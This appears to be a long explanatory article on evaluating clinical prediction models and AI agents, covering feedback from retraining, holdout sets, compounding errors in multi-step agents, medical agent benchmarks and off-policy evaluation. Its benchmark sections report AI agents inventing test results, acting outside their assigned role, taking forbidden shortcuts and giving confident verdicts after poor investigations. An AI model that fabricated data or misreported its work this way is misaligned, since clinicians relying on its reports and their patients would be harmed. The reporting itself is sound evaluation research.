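An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable forecast can differ from the most accurate one. Half of a set of coins are red and half are blue. Without a forecast, red coins land heads 70% of the time and blue coins 30%. For every 10 points by which the forecast for red coins exceeds 50%, their chance of heads rises by 2 points, and the reverse holds for blue coins. A forecaster who predicts 70% for red coins sees 74% heads, predicts 74% next time and sees 74.8%, and eventually settles at 75%. That forecast is stable and exactly matches the share of heads, with an average squared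 error of 0.188. A forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower error, 0.183, even though only 77% of red coins would land heads. The more extreme forecast makes the coins easier to predict, by enough to outweigh its poor calibration. Repeated retraining would correct the calibration but bring the forecast back to 75%, where the error is higher.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the model's error function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. But a treatment threshold breaks the condition about small changes, because moving a prediction from 24.9% to 25.1% can change the treatment of an entire group. The retraining loop has no stable prediction, because any prediction of 25% or more leads to a risk of 20%, and any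 lower prediction leads to a risk of 40%.

### Stable models with poor outcomes

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that calibrated predictions are possible even with a threshold, if they can include some randomness. This settles a dispute that goes back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them wrong.

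But calibrated predictions can still be bad for patients. In the retraining loop, a model could randomly give three-quarters of the group a prediction just above 25% and the rest a prediction just below it. Doctors would treat three-quarters of the group, and 25% overall would have the complication, as predicted. That is 50 more complications per 1,000 people than if doctors treated everyone. The gentler version of the loop is worse, because its predictions settle at a correct 28.6% with 43% of the group untreated, which means 86 more complications per 1,000 than if doctors treated everyone.

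Calibrated predictions can also be nearly useless as forecasts. Perdomo describes an event whose probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the prediction. Only predictions close to 50% are calibrated, and they are no more informative than a coin toss. A forecaster who always predicted 0%, or always 100%, would be right 99% of the time.

Choosing the performatively optimal model does not necessarily protect patients either. Suppose a disease kills 80% of untreated patients and 40% of treated ones, and doctors withhold treatment as futile if the predicted risk of death is above 70%. A model that predicts 40% is correct, because doctors treat the patients and 40% die. A model that predicts 80% is also correct, because doctors withhold treatment and 80% die. Both models are stable, so retraining would never move the hospital from one to the other. The model that predicts 80%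 is performatively optimal because its average squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the other model, even though twice as many patients die when doctors use it. Its error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when 80% of patients die than when 40% do.

Perdomo notes that performative prediction can replace squared error with a measure that favours particular outcomes, such as survival. But finding the best model is still difficult. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a hospital can check whether a model is stable using only the data produced under that model, but to check whether it is optimal, the hospital must know what would happen under every alternative.

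### Strong feedback

Retraining can sometimes recover useful information even when feedback is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a website that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes videos with longer predicted times. Suppose people would watch one video for 2 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing. With ordinary retraining, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty halves each new prediction, the predictions settle at 4 minutes. For a video that people would watch for 1 minute without promotion, they settle at 2 minutes.

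The predictions are too low, because people watch these videos for 8 minutes and 4 minutes. But they are in the right proportion, so the website can still rank the videos by quality. This depends on the feedback being equally strong for both. If each predicted minute added 1.8 minutes of viewing for the worse video, its prediction would settle at 5 minutes and the website would rank it above the better one.

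Hardt also shows that a few rounds of retraining can reveal what would happen without feedback. In the gentler hospital example, three successive predictions were 24%, 30.4% and 27.84%. The prediction rose by 6.4 points and then fell by 2.56, so the second change was −0.4 times the first. The untreated risk is therefore 30.4 + 0.4 × 24 = 40%, which is correct. This method does not require an untreated group, but it assumes the response to predictions is linear and nothing else changes. If the untreated risk had risen to 45% in the year before the last retraining, the third prediction would have been 31.3%, and the same calculation would have put the untreated risk at only 27%. Doctors who relied on that figure would have treated 54% of the group instead of 90%.

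### Changes from outside

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts an ageing population, which would change a hospital's cases anyway, with a triage system that alters which patients arrive and when. ACP Internist reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off.

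In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) studied retraining by treating the data as a mixture of one part that responds to the model and another that changes independently. Retraining handles feedback more easily when the independent part is larger, because the model influences less of the data. But if the independent part changes quickly, each new model is already out of date when a hospital starts using it.

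The two kinds of change can look identical in the records. Suppose the recorded risk falls from 40% to 20% after a hospital introduces a model. Doctors may have treated everyone, or they may have ignored the model while a milder strain of the infection halved the risk. A model retrained on the new records predicts 20% either way. That prediction is right if the milder strain caused the fall, and treatment is then no longer worthwhile. But if treatment caused the fall, the model underestimates the risk without treatment, and patients will suffer if doctors stop treating them.

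A fixed test set can't show whether treatment or a milder strain made the complication less common. If the set dates from before the model's introduction, 40% of its patients have the complication, so the original model will do well on it and the retrained model badly, whichever the cause. Replacing the test set with recent records reverses the ranking but still doesn't identify the cause.

### Recording treatment and holding out patients

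Recording which patients doctors treated would resolve this example, and Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how predictions influence decisions. This takes little effort, and most other remedies are harder without it. But Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn that it may not be enough. It is often hard to tell how much a score influenced a doctor's decision. There may also be no untreated patients, and any there are will not be a fair sample of the group, as in the earlier infection example.

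Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore propose a random holdout set. In their version, the hospital calculates no score for the patients in this set, doctors treat them as they would have without the model, and the next model is trained on their outcomes. Unlike an old test set, the holdout set also reflects changes that the model didn't cause.

In the retraining loop, the hospital could withhold the model's recommendations for 100 of the 1,000 people each year. If doctors would not have treated these people without a model, about 40 would have the complication instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for their risk would run from about 30% to 50%, entirely above the treatment threshold, so the next model would almost certainly recommend treatment again. This holdout set would cause 20 extra complications a year, compared with an average of 100 from the loop.

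A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but deprives more people of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best holdout size for ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. For a health system with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they calculated a holdout set of about 10,300 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,100 to 12,400). A method with fewer assumptions gave about 13,300. The researchers lacked the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients.

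Small hospitals would have to hold out a much larger share of their patients. Under common assumptions, the best size for a holdout set grows with the square root of the population. By that rule, a hospital with 4,000 pregnancies would need to hold out about 1,000 women, or roughly a quarter. This makes holdout sets more practical for a national health service, or for hospitals that pool their data.

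Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be less ethical not to have a holdout set of patients treated without scores, because everyone then receives care based on a biased score. A holdout set also gives the hospital a concurrent control group. Their ethical argument is convincing when ordinary care is reasonably good and the population is large. It is much weaker when missing a prediction could be fatal, and they concede that a holdout set may then be unacceptable. Doctors may also learn from the scores and apply that knowledge to patients in the holdout set, which would bias the results. Assigning some doctors only to patients with scores and others only to patients without them would reduce this problem.

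### Testing for feedback

Before paying for any of these remedies, an organisation may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is:

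N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

This gives about 40 cases per group for rates of 40% and 20%, and about 4,600 for rates of 40% and 38%. Both figures are low, because a test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time. Researchers would need roughly twice as many cases to detect it 80% of the time.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a page is not really a prediction, so the case study is better evidence about how hard small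 effects are to detect than about how common feedback is.

The test can also miss large effects that cancel out, as when a treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half equally. To detect these effects, researchers would have to compare outcomes within each subgroup, which requires more cases. A hospital couldn't ethically give doctors random predictions about seriously ill patients. A cluster-randomised trial would avoid this, but it would test the effect of showing doctors the model's scores, not the effect of a high score compared with a low one.

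## Why do correct steps and correct answers not add up to good results?

Retraining can carry a model's errors from one year's patients to the next, while an agent working through a long task can carry its errors from one step to the next within seconds. If an agent booking a trip picks a flight on the wrong day, it will then look for a hotel on the wrong day too. Evaluators often score each step separately or check only the final answer. Step scores don't measure how far an error spreads or whether the agent fixes it, and a correct final answer can come from careless work that would have failed in another case.

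### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and fails if the agent leaves any error uncorrected. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.8% of its steps right.

An agent that makes more errors can still complete more tasks if it repairs them. Suppose a second agent gets only 95% of its steps right but repairs nine errors in ten before they do damage. Lasting errors then occur in 0.5% of its steps, and its chance of completing the 50-step task is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%.

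| Steps right first time | Errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 61% |
| 95% | None | 8% |
| 95% | Nine in ten | 78% |

Anyone who chose between the first and last agents by step accuracy would pick the worse one.

Real errors are seldom independent, and this can raise the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent misunderstands one request in ten, getting 10% of the steps wrong in those tasks and none wrong in the others. Its step accuracy is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its tasks instead of the 61% expected with independent errors. Agents with the same step accuracy can therefore complete very different shares of their tasks, depending on whether their errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few tasks.

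### Situations the expert never reached

Errors can also make further errors more likely. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions. A person plays a driving video game while a program records each screen image and the person's steering at that moment. A simple model then learns to predict the steering from the image. It predicts well, even on images held back from training, but when it drives the car itself, it fails three or four times per lap. More recordings of the person's driving do not solve the problem.

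The cause is distribution shift. The person stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few images from the edge. When a small steering error takes the model there, it is more likely to make another error and drift further off course. Testing on the held-out images could not reveal this weakness because they also came from the person's driving.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such errors can cost. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps. If each error spoiled only one step, the expected number of bad steps would be Tε. In the worst case, the learner is lost after its first error and gets everything after it wrong. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. *Toward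 the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds up the possibilities:

expected bad steps = Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹

This sum can never exceed T²ε. With an error rate of 1%, the two cases compare as follows.

| Steps in the task | Bad steps if errors stay separate | Bad steps if the first error is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |

Doubling the task length, T, doubles the damage when each error affects only its own step, but more than triples it when the first error ruins every later step. Most real tasks fall between these two cases. Bagnell suggests thinking of T as how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

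The same weakness affects any test that stops a recording of an expert's work at various points and checks whether an agent would take the same next step. Such a test costs little money to run and is easy to repeat, but it measures ε only in situations the expert reached, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

### Learning to recover

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the driving game, it works like this:

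1. The learned model drives the car.
2. For every image it meets, the expert records how they would have steered, without taking control.
3. The researchers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new model.
4. The new model drives, and the process repeats.

If the model drifts to the edge of the road, the next round of training includes the expert's advice on getting back. DAgger reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of expert examples.

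With DAgger, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and the expected number of bad steps can fall to about Tε. This requires a model that can learn the right action across those situations with an error rate of only ε, and it requires mistakes that can be corrected. If an expert who took over after a mistake would need up to u steps to make up for it, the expected loss is at most about uTε steps. For a 50-step task with a 1% error rate, that limit is one step if recovery takes two steps. If a mistake can lose all 50 steps, the limit is 25, which equals T²ε, so DAgger guarantees nothing better than the original limit.

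*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, a learner who can consult the expert does no better than one who only copies recordings of the expert. Advice on how to recover is useless after an irreversible mistake. A software agent can restore a file from a backup, but it cannot unsend an email. Similarly, a doctor can order a forgotten blood test an hour later but cannot take back a drug the patient has swallowed.

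Even with DAgger, sensible steps can combine badly. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot could. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one. Each turn was reasonable given what the camera showed at that moment, but the controller had no memory of the tree beside it.

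### From exam questions to consultations

A doctor has to find the relevant facts that a medical exam question supplies. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned questions from MedQA, a collection based on the United States medical licensing exam, into simulated consultations. One language model plays the doctor and can ask up to 20 questions or request tests. A second plays the patient, a third supplies test results, and a fourth checks the final diagnosis.

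The researchers first released the test in 2024, and the models they evaluated are now outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62% of the cases correctly, GPT-4 52% and Llama 2 only 4.5%. Some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of what it had been on the original questions, and MedQA scores only weakly predicted success in the consultations. When the researchers allowed 10 interactions instead of 20, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. Its medical knowledge was the same, but it had less chance to gather information.

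The simulated patient also affects the score. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient and 46% when Mixtral, a weaker model, did. Three human doctors averaged 54% under the same rules, but the margin of error was 28.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how the models compared with doctors.

A correct diagnosis may also do little good if the patient does not trust it. Schmidgall and colleagues told some simulated patients to behave as if they had already diagnosed themselves. None of the biases they tested lowered GPT-4's accuracy by more than four points, but these patients' confidence in their doctor fell by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. Real patients may react differently, but a test that scores only the diagnosis would miss any loss of confidence.

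Later models have managed whole cases well. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a commercial simulator used to train doctors. The agent had to examine virtual patients, order tests and give treatment while time passed. Compared with more than 14,000 runs by medical students, it did as well or better on the share of cases solved, the time taken and diagnostic accuracy. It talked to the patients less than the students or an expert emergency doctor did.

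The study covered only four cases, but it shows that language models do not always fail at multi-step work. It is unclear how well this result carries over to hospitals. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, notes that most studies of medical agents rely on public datasets, old records, simulations or limited expert evaluation.

### A team of the best components

If each part of a job has its own score, an obvious way to build a good system is to choose the top scorer for each part. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston hospital with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

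The researchers divided diagnosis into three jobs: ordering tests, interpreting the laboratory results and naming the disease. They used half of the cases to test eight language models and choose the best one for each job. GPT-4o was best at ordering tests, GPT-4.1 at interpreting results and Gemini 2.0 Flash at naming the disease. They then used 1,190 new cases to compare this "best of breed" team with 25 other teams and with each model working alone.

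| System | Correct diagnoses | Cases with invented test results |
|---|---|---|
| Team of the best components | 67.7% | 165 |
| Best other team | 77.4% | 5 |
| Best single model | 75.6% | Not reported |

Choosing the best of 25 teams after the test exaggerates the gap a little, but the "best of breed" team was more accurate than only two of the other 25 teams and one of the eight single models. The winning team used two of the same models in different roles, with Gemini 2.0 Flash ordering and interpreting the tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis.

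In 84 cases, GPT-4o stopped ordering tests before it had gathered essential information, such as a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself and made up the results. The team's rules did not allow Gemini to order tests, so it had no legitimate way to get the missing information. But missing information can explain only about half of the 165 cases with invented results. Bedi and colleagues suspect that the models also misread each other's output because they present information differently.

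How the researchers chose the components probably contributed too. They chose the model for ordering tests by its coverage of recommended tests divided by the number it ordered, which favours a model that orders few. GPT-4o ordered about six per patient. They chose Gemini for its diagnoses in cases where it had ordered the tests itself, but in the team it had to work from tests another model had chosen, much as the driving model had to steer from positions that the human driver never reached. These are older models and the hand-offs were rigid, so a current team might do better. But a buyer who assembles a system from separately tested products faces the same risk.

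### Correct verdicts from poor investigations

An agent can also reach the right answer through steps that shouldn't be trusted. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 cases from real hospital records. Each case poses a question that a medical auditor might have to settle, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searches the record, consults the relevant guidelines and gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, the record lacks necessary data, or the evidence is medically ambiguous.

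Doctors wrote rules for each type of question, listing checks an agent must make and shortcuts it must not take. One forbidden shortcut is to treat the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. This usually gives the right verdict in a hospital that does scans promptly, but often gives the wrong one in a hospital with long queues. An agent that relies on the shortcut can therefore score well in the test and fail elsewhere.

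The systems' accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. When Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct verdicts reached without a forbidden shortcut, every system's score fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and their ranking changed.

| System | Correct verdicts | Correct, with no forbidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% |
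| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% |

One case shows that the quality of an agent's verdict may not match the quality of its investigation. A patient with cirrhosis was confused because a failing liver had let toxins build up, and the agents had to decide whether the record established the trigger. Chatrath and colleagues explain that the patient had stopped taking a medicine that clears the toxins, which is a plausible trigger. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested it for infection, the most dangerous possibility, so the correct verdict was that the record lacked the data needed to establish the trigger.

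Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of them ruled out the infection without a test of the fluid. Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that the test was missing, but it still answered no. The three systems that gave the correct verdict had met none of the requirements for a proper investigation, and they stated their confidence in the verdict as 0%, 50% and 95%. Someone checking only the verdicts would have rated these three above GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done far more of the investigation.

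Repeating the work seldom exposes such errors. Over three attempts at each case, the systems mostly repeated the same mistakes. The share of cases a system got right every time was only 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points below its average accuracy. If errors were independent across attempts, a system with 75% accuracy would be right all three times in only 42% of cases, a drop of 33 points. To correct nine errors in ten, an agent therefore needs something better than a second try, such as new information or a different kind of check.

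GPT-5.5's first place on the benchmark is doubtful because it was one of three models whose votes determined most of the reference verdicts, and it also judged whether the systems had followed the rules. Doctors agreed with 64 of 70 sampled reference verdicts, but they worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves. The general finding is more secure, because every system lost several points when shortcuts counted against it, including the other two voting models or their close relatives.

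### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In the liver case, GPT-5.6 Sol made the mistake of ignoring a gap it had noticed. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in scientific work by giving eight models 203 tasks in the life sciences, many with a hidden problem in the data or the method. In one task, a program's default setting is wrong for the type of data. The program runs without an error message and produces a result that looks complete but underestimates the quantity the scientist wants to know.

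For faulty data, an agent earns some credit for noticing that something is wrong, more for diagnosing the fault, and full credit only if it also takes suitable action. For analyses, the researchers separately scored whether the agent recognised the problem and whether its conclusions reflected it. Agents fully recognised the problem in 425 analyses. A test that scored only recognition would have counted all of these as successes, but in 126 of them (30%) the agent's conclusions only partly accounted for the problem. That share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

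The models also often rejected sound data. Each model received eight sound datasets, and together they accepted only 19 of the 64. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted one of its eight, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. In diagnostic terms, these agents had poor specificity. An agent that rejected every dataset would catch every fault but be of little use, because rejecting good data can waste a scientist's time or discard a real result.

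Averages can hide such weaknesses. GLM-5.3 scored 100 out of 100 for preparing data on protein structure but 3.5 for analysing gene-editing experiments, yet its overall score was 70.5. Huang and colleagues partly guard against this by using a geometric mean across the three levels of work (preparing data, analysing it and proposing hypotheses). Scores of 100, 100 and 10 have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of 46. The benchmark shows where agents fail, but it doesn't measure how errors at one level affect the next, because each level started from fresh material.

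### Changing the facts about a patient

A system can give correct answers without using the patient's record. Suppose a standard drug is right for 80 of 100 cancer patients, and the other 20 have already taken it without success. A system that recommends the drug to everyone is right 80% of the time. One way to detect such a system is to change a fact in the record that should matter and see whether the advice changes.

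*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) did this with 224 cancer cases and six models. Turk wrote down in advance how each change should affect the advice. For example, if a breast cancer no longer has a protein called HER2, the model should stop recommending drugs that target it. A model scored 1 for changing its advice correctly, 0.5 for mentioning the new fact without acting on it properly, and 0 for no change. Turk calls the average the Causal Sensitivity Score and compared it with a score for how well the original advice matched the treatments a panel of specialists had agreed on.

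The models ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two scores. GPT-5 came first for agreement with the specialists but fourth for sensitivity, while Grok 4.20 came last for agreement and first for sensitivity. With only six models, this could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The scores for particular facts are more informative. The models scored between 58% and 87% when Turk added a note that an earlier treatment had failed, but none scored above 17% when he changed whether the patient had had surgery.

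Much of the alarming surgery result may come from the test itself. Turk's program sometimes deleted an operation from one part of a chart while other parts still implied that it had happened. A sensible doctor might assume that the missing entry was a clerical error and keep the same advice. Medical professionals who checked 49 of the surgery examples found 29 medically incoherent. Turk reports that the scores stayed low when he excluded those, but that left only 20 examples.

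He also ran the models as agents that looked up sections of the chart themselves. Five of the six then got better at responding to changes in surgery, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%, although it had opened the same sections as the others. An evaluator who checked only whether it had retrieved the right information would have found nothing wrong.

### What step and component scores can predict

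Step and component scores are still the best way to find out where a system goes wrong. The overall accuracy of Bedi and colleagues' AI team showed that it had a problem, but its designers could tell what to fix from the counts of missing scans and invented results. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue for scoring the whole course of a case but still consider tests of separate abilities valuable. They also warn that several routes through a case can be safe, so an evaluator who insists on one will penalise good work.

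A low component score can be enough to reject a system. If an agent fails to order a scan for 7% of patients, and nobody can make the diagnosis without that scan, the system can diagnose at most 93% of patients correctly, however good its other parts are. But a high component score doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy for the whole system.

How well a score for a system's steps predicts the final result depends largely on what the score measures. Across the 34 systems that Bedi and colleagues tested, the score for ordering tests efficiently had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). In CliniCARE-Bench, the correlation between the quality of a system's investigation and its accuracy is about 0.4, rising to about 0.7 without Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose investigations were unusually poor for its accuracy. The CliniCARE-Bench figures come from only 16 systems, but a plausible reason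 for the difference is that the doctors who wrote its rules listed the checks on which each verdict depended, whereas the efficiency score rewarded a system for ordering few tests even if it skipped the one that mattered.

Component scores also predict overall results better when the component is tested on inputs from the rest of the system, and when one error doesn't cause others or is easy to undo. A program that labels 1,000 unrelated scans with 99% accuracy will get about 990 right. An agent with 99% accuracy per step may finish only about 61% of its 50-step tasks if it can't recover from errors, or far more if it can. Measuring its actual completion rate requires a test that lets it run from beginning to end.

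## How can a new policy be valued from records made under an old one?

The most direct way to find out how well a system works is to run it from beginning to end, but a hospital can't try an unproven treatment policy on patients to see how many survive. It may, however, have years of records of what doctors did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses such records, produced under one policy (the behaviour policy), to estimate how well a different one (the target policy) would do. The estimate can be correct even if no one has ever followed the target policy, but it often rests on a small fraction of the records and depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from them.

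### Value and agreement

For a policy π and trajectories of H steps, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy's value, or average total reward, as:

value of π = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H)

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the examples below, γ is 1, so all rewards count equally. If the only reward is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who does not, the policy's value is the recovery rate.

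Counting how often the new policy makes the same choice as the doctors is easier, but it measures how similar the new policy is to the old one, not how good it is. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same illness. Doctors give drug A to 900 of them, and 70% recover. They give drug B to the other 100, chosen at random, and 80% recover. The policy "always A" matches the doctors' choices for 90% of patients and "always B" for only 10%, even though B is the better drug.

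Some researchers have looked instead at whether patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tests this approach on intensive-care records by plotting the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but this doesn't show that the policy is good, because the plots had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

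Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. For the policy of never treating, the gap equals the dose given, so the plot shows only that patients on high doses died more often. The other two policies mostly recommended doses that were tiny on the scale of the plot, so their plots looked much the same.

### Reweighting a single decision

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between what the doctors did and what the new policy would do. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied this old statistical technique to reinforcement learning. In the drug example, "always B" would give B to all 1,000 patients, but the doctors gave it to only one in ten, so each B patient counts ten times. Eighty of them recovered, so the estimated value is (80 × 10) / 1,000, or 80%. The patients who received A are not counted,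 because the new policy would never give A.

In general, each record gets a weight equal to the probability of the recorded action under the target policy (π), divided by its probability under the behaviour policy (b):

weight = π(action | situation) / b(action | situation)

estimated value = total of (weight × reward) / number of records

This works because an action appears in the records with probability b. Multiplying by π / b cancels b and leaves π, the probability that the new policy would choose the action. Counting untreated frail patients five times and other untreated patients 1.25 times in the earlier infection example was importance sampling for the policy of never giving antibiotics.

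The target policy can also involve chance. If it gave each drug half the time, a patient who received B would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and a patient who received A would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9. The estimate would be (80 × 5 + 630 × 5/9) / 1,000, or 75%, midway between the two recovery rates.

### Effective sample size

The records cover 1,000 patients, but the estimate for "always B" uses only the 100 who received B. If 80% of those 100 recovered, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from about 72% to 88%. If all 1,000 had received B and recovered at the same rate, the interval would run from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

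The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted records:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for "always B" is (100 × 10)² / (100 × 10²) = 100. For the policy that gives each drug half the time, it is 360, because that policy is closer to what the doctors did and gives every patient's record some weight. As *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) explains, the effective sample size ranges from 1, when one record has all the weight, to the total number of records, when all the weights are equal.

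The formula is only a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the formula ignores the quantity being estimated. The effective sample size for "always B" is 100 whether the outcome is recovery or a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A hundred patients are enough for a rough estimate of the recovery rate, but most groups of that size would contain no case of the side effect.

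### Sequences of decisions

For a sequence of decisions, importance sampling compares the probability of the whole trajectory under the two policies. The factors that describe the environment are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight of a record is the product of the weights for its separate decisions:

weight of a trajectory = π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_H | s_H) / b(a_H | s_H)

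This method works without knowledge of how the illness develops, but the multiplication quickly reduces the number of usable records. Suppose each record contains ten decisions, the new policy allows only one choice each time, and the doctors made that choice half the time. The chance that all ten match is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 records, about ten would have a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

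A new policy that stays close to current practice matches far more records. If the doctors made the policy's preferred choice 90% of the time, about 35% of the ten-decision records would match it throughout. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude that learning from such records is most reliable for refining existing treatment and less reliable for discovering new approaches.

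### Less variance in exchange for some bias

Per-decision importance sampling wastes fewer records when rewards arrive along the way. A decision in week 5 cannot change what happened in week 1, so Precup and colleagues weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. Suppose a ten-week treatment has one decision at the start of each week and a reward for every good week. In the example with 10,000 records, about 5,000 would count towards the estimate for week 1, about 2,500 towards week 2, and only about ten towards week 10. The estimate remains unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the whole study were repeated many times. The method does not help when the only reward comes at the end, as with survival.

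Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Suppose that by chance 110 patients had received drug B instead of 100, and 88 of them had recovered. The recovery rate would still be 80%, but the ordinary estimate would be (88 × 10) / 1,000, or 88%. The weighted estimate would be (88 × 10) / (110 × 10), or 80%.

The weighted version is more stable but biased, which is easiest to see with a single record. For the policy that gives each drug half the time, the ordinary estimate from one patient is 0% if the patient did not recover, 56% if the patient recovered on A, and 500% if the patient recovered on B. These estimates are poor individually, but they average to the correct 75%. In the weighted version, the single weight cancels, so the estimate is either 0% or 100%. Its average is 71%, the recovery rate under the doctors' policy.

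Although the weighted estimate is biased, it is usually closer to the truth. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, judge estimators by their mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. With one patient, this error is 1.63 for the ordinary estimate and 0.21 for the weighted one. As records accumulate, the weighted estimate moves from the old policy's value towards the new policy's value. With few effective records, it can make the new policy's value look closer to the old policy's than it is, hiding an improvement or a harm.

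Weighting can also produce an estimate that describes the wrong patients. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have short stays with two decisions and half have long stays with ten, and each decision again matches half the time. About 125 of the short records will match on every decision. There is a 61% chance that none of the long ones will, in which case the weighted estimate reflects only patients with short stays, who may have been less ill to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that the patients whose records match can be unrepresentative as well as few.

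### Learned simulators and fitted Q-evaluation

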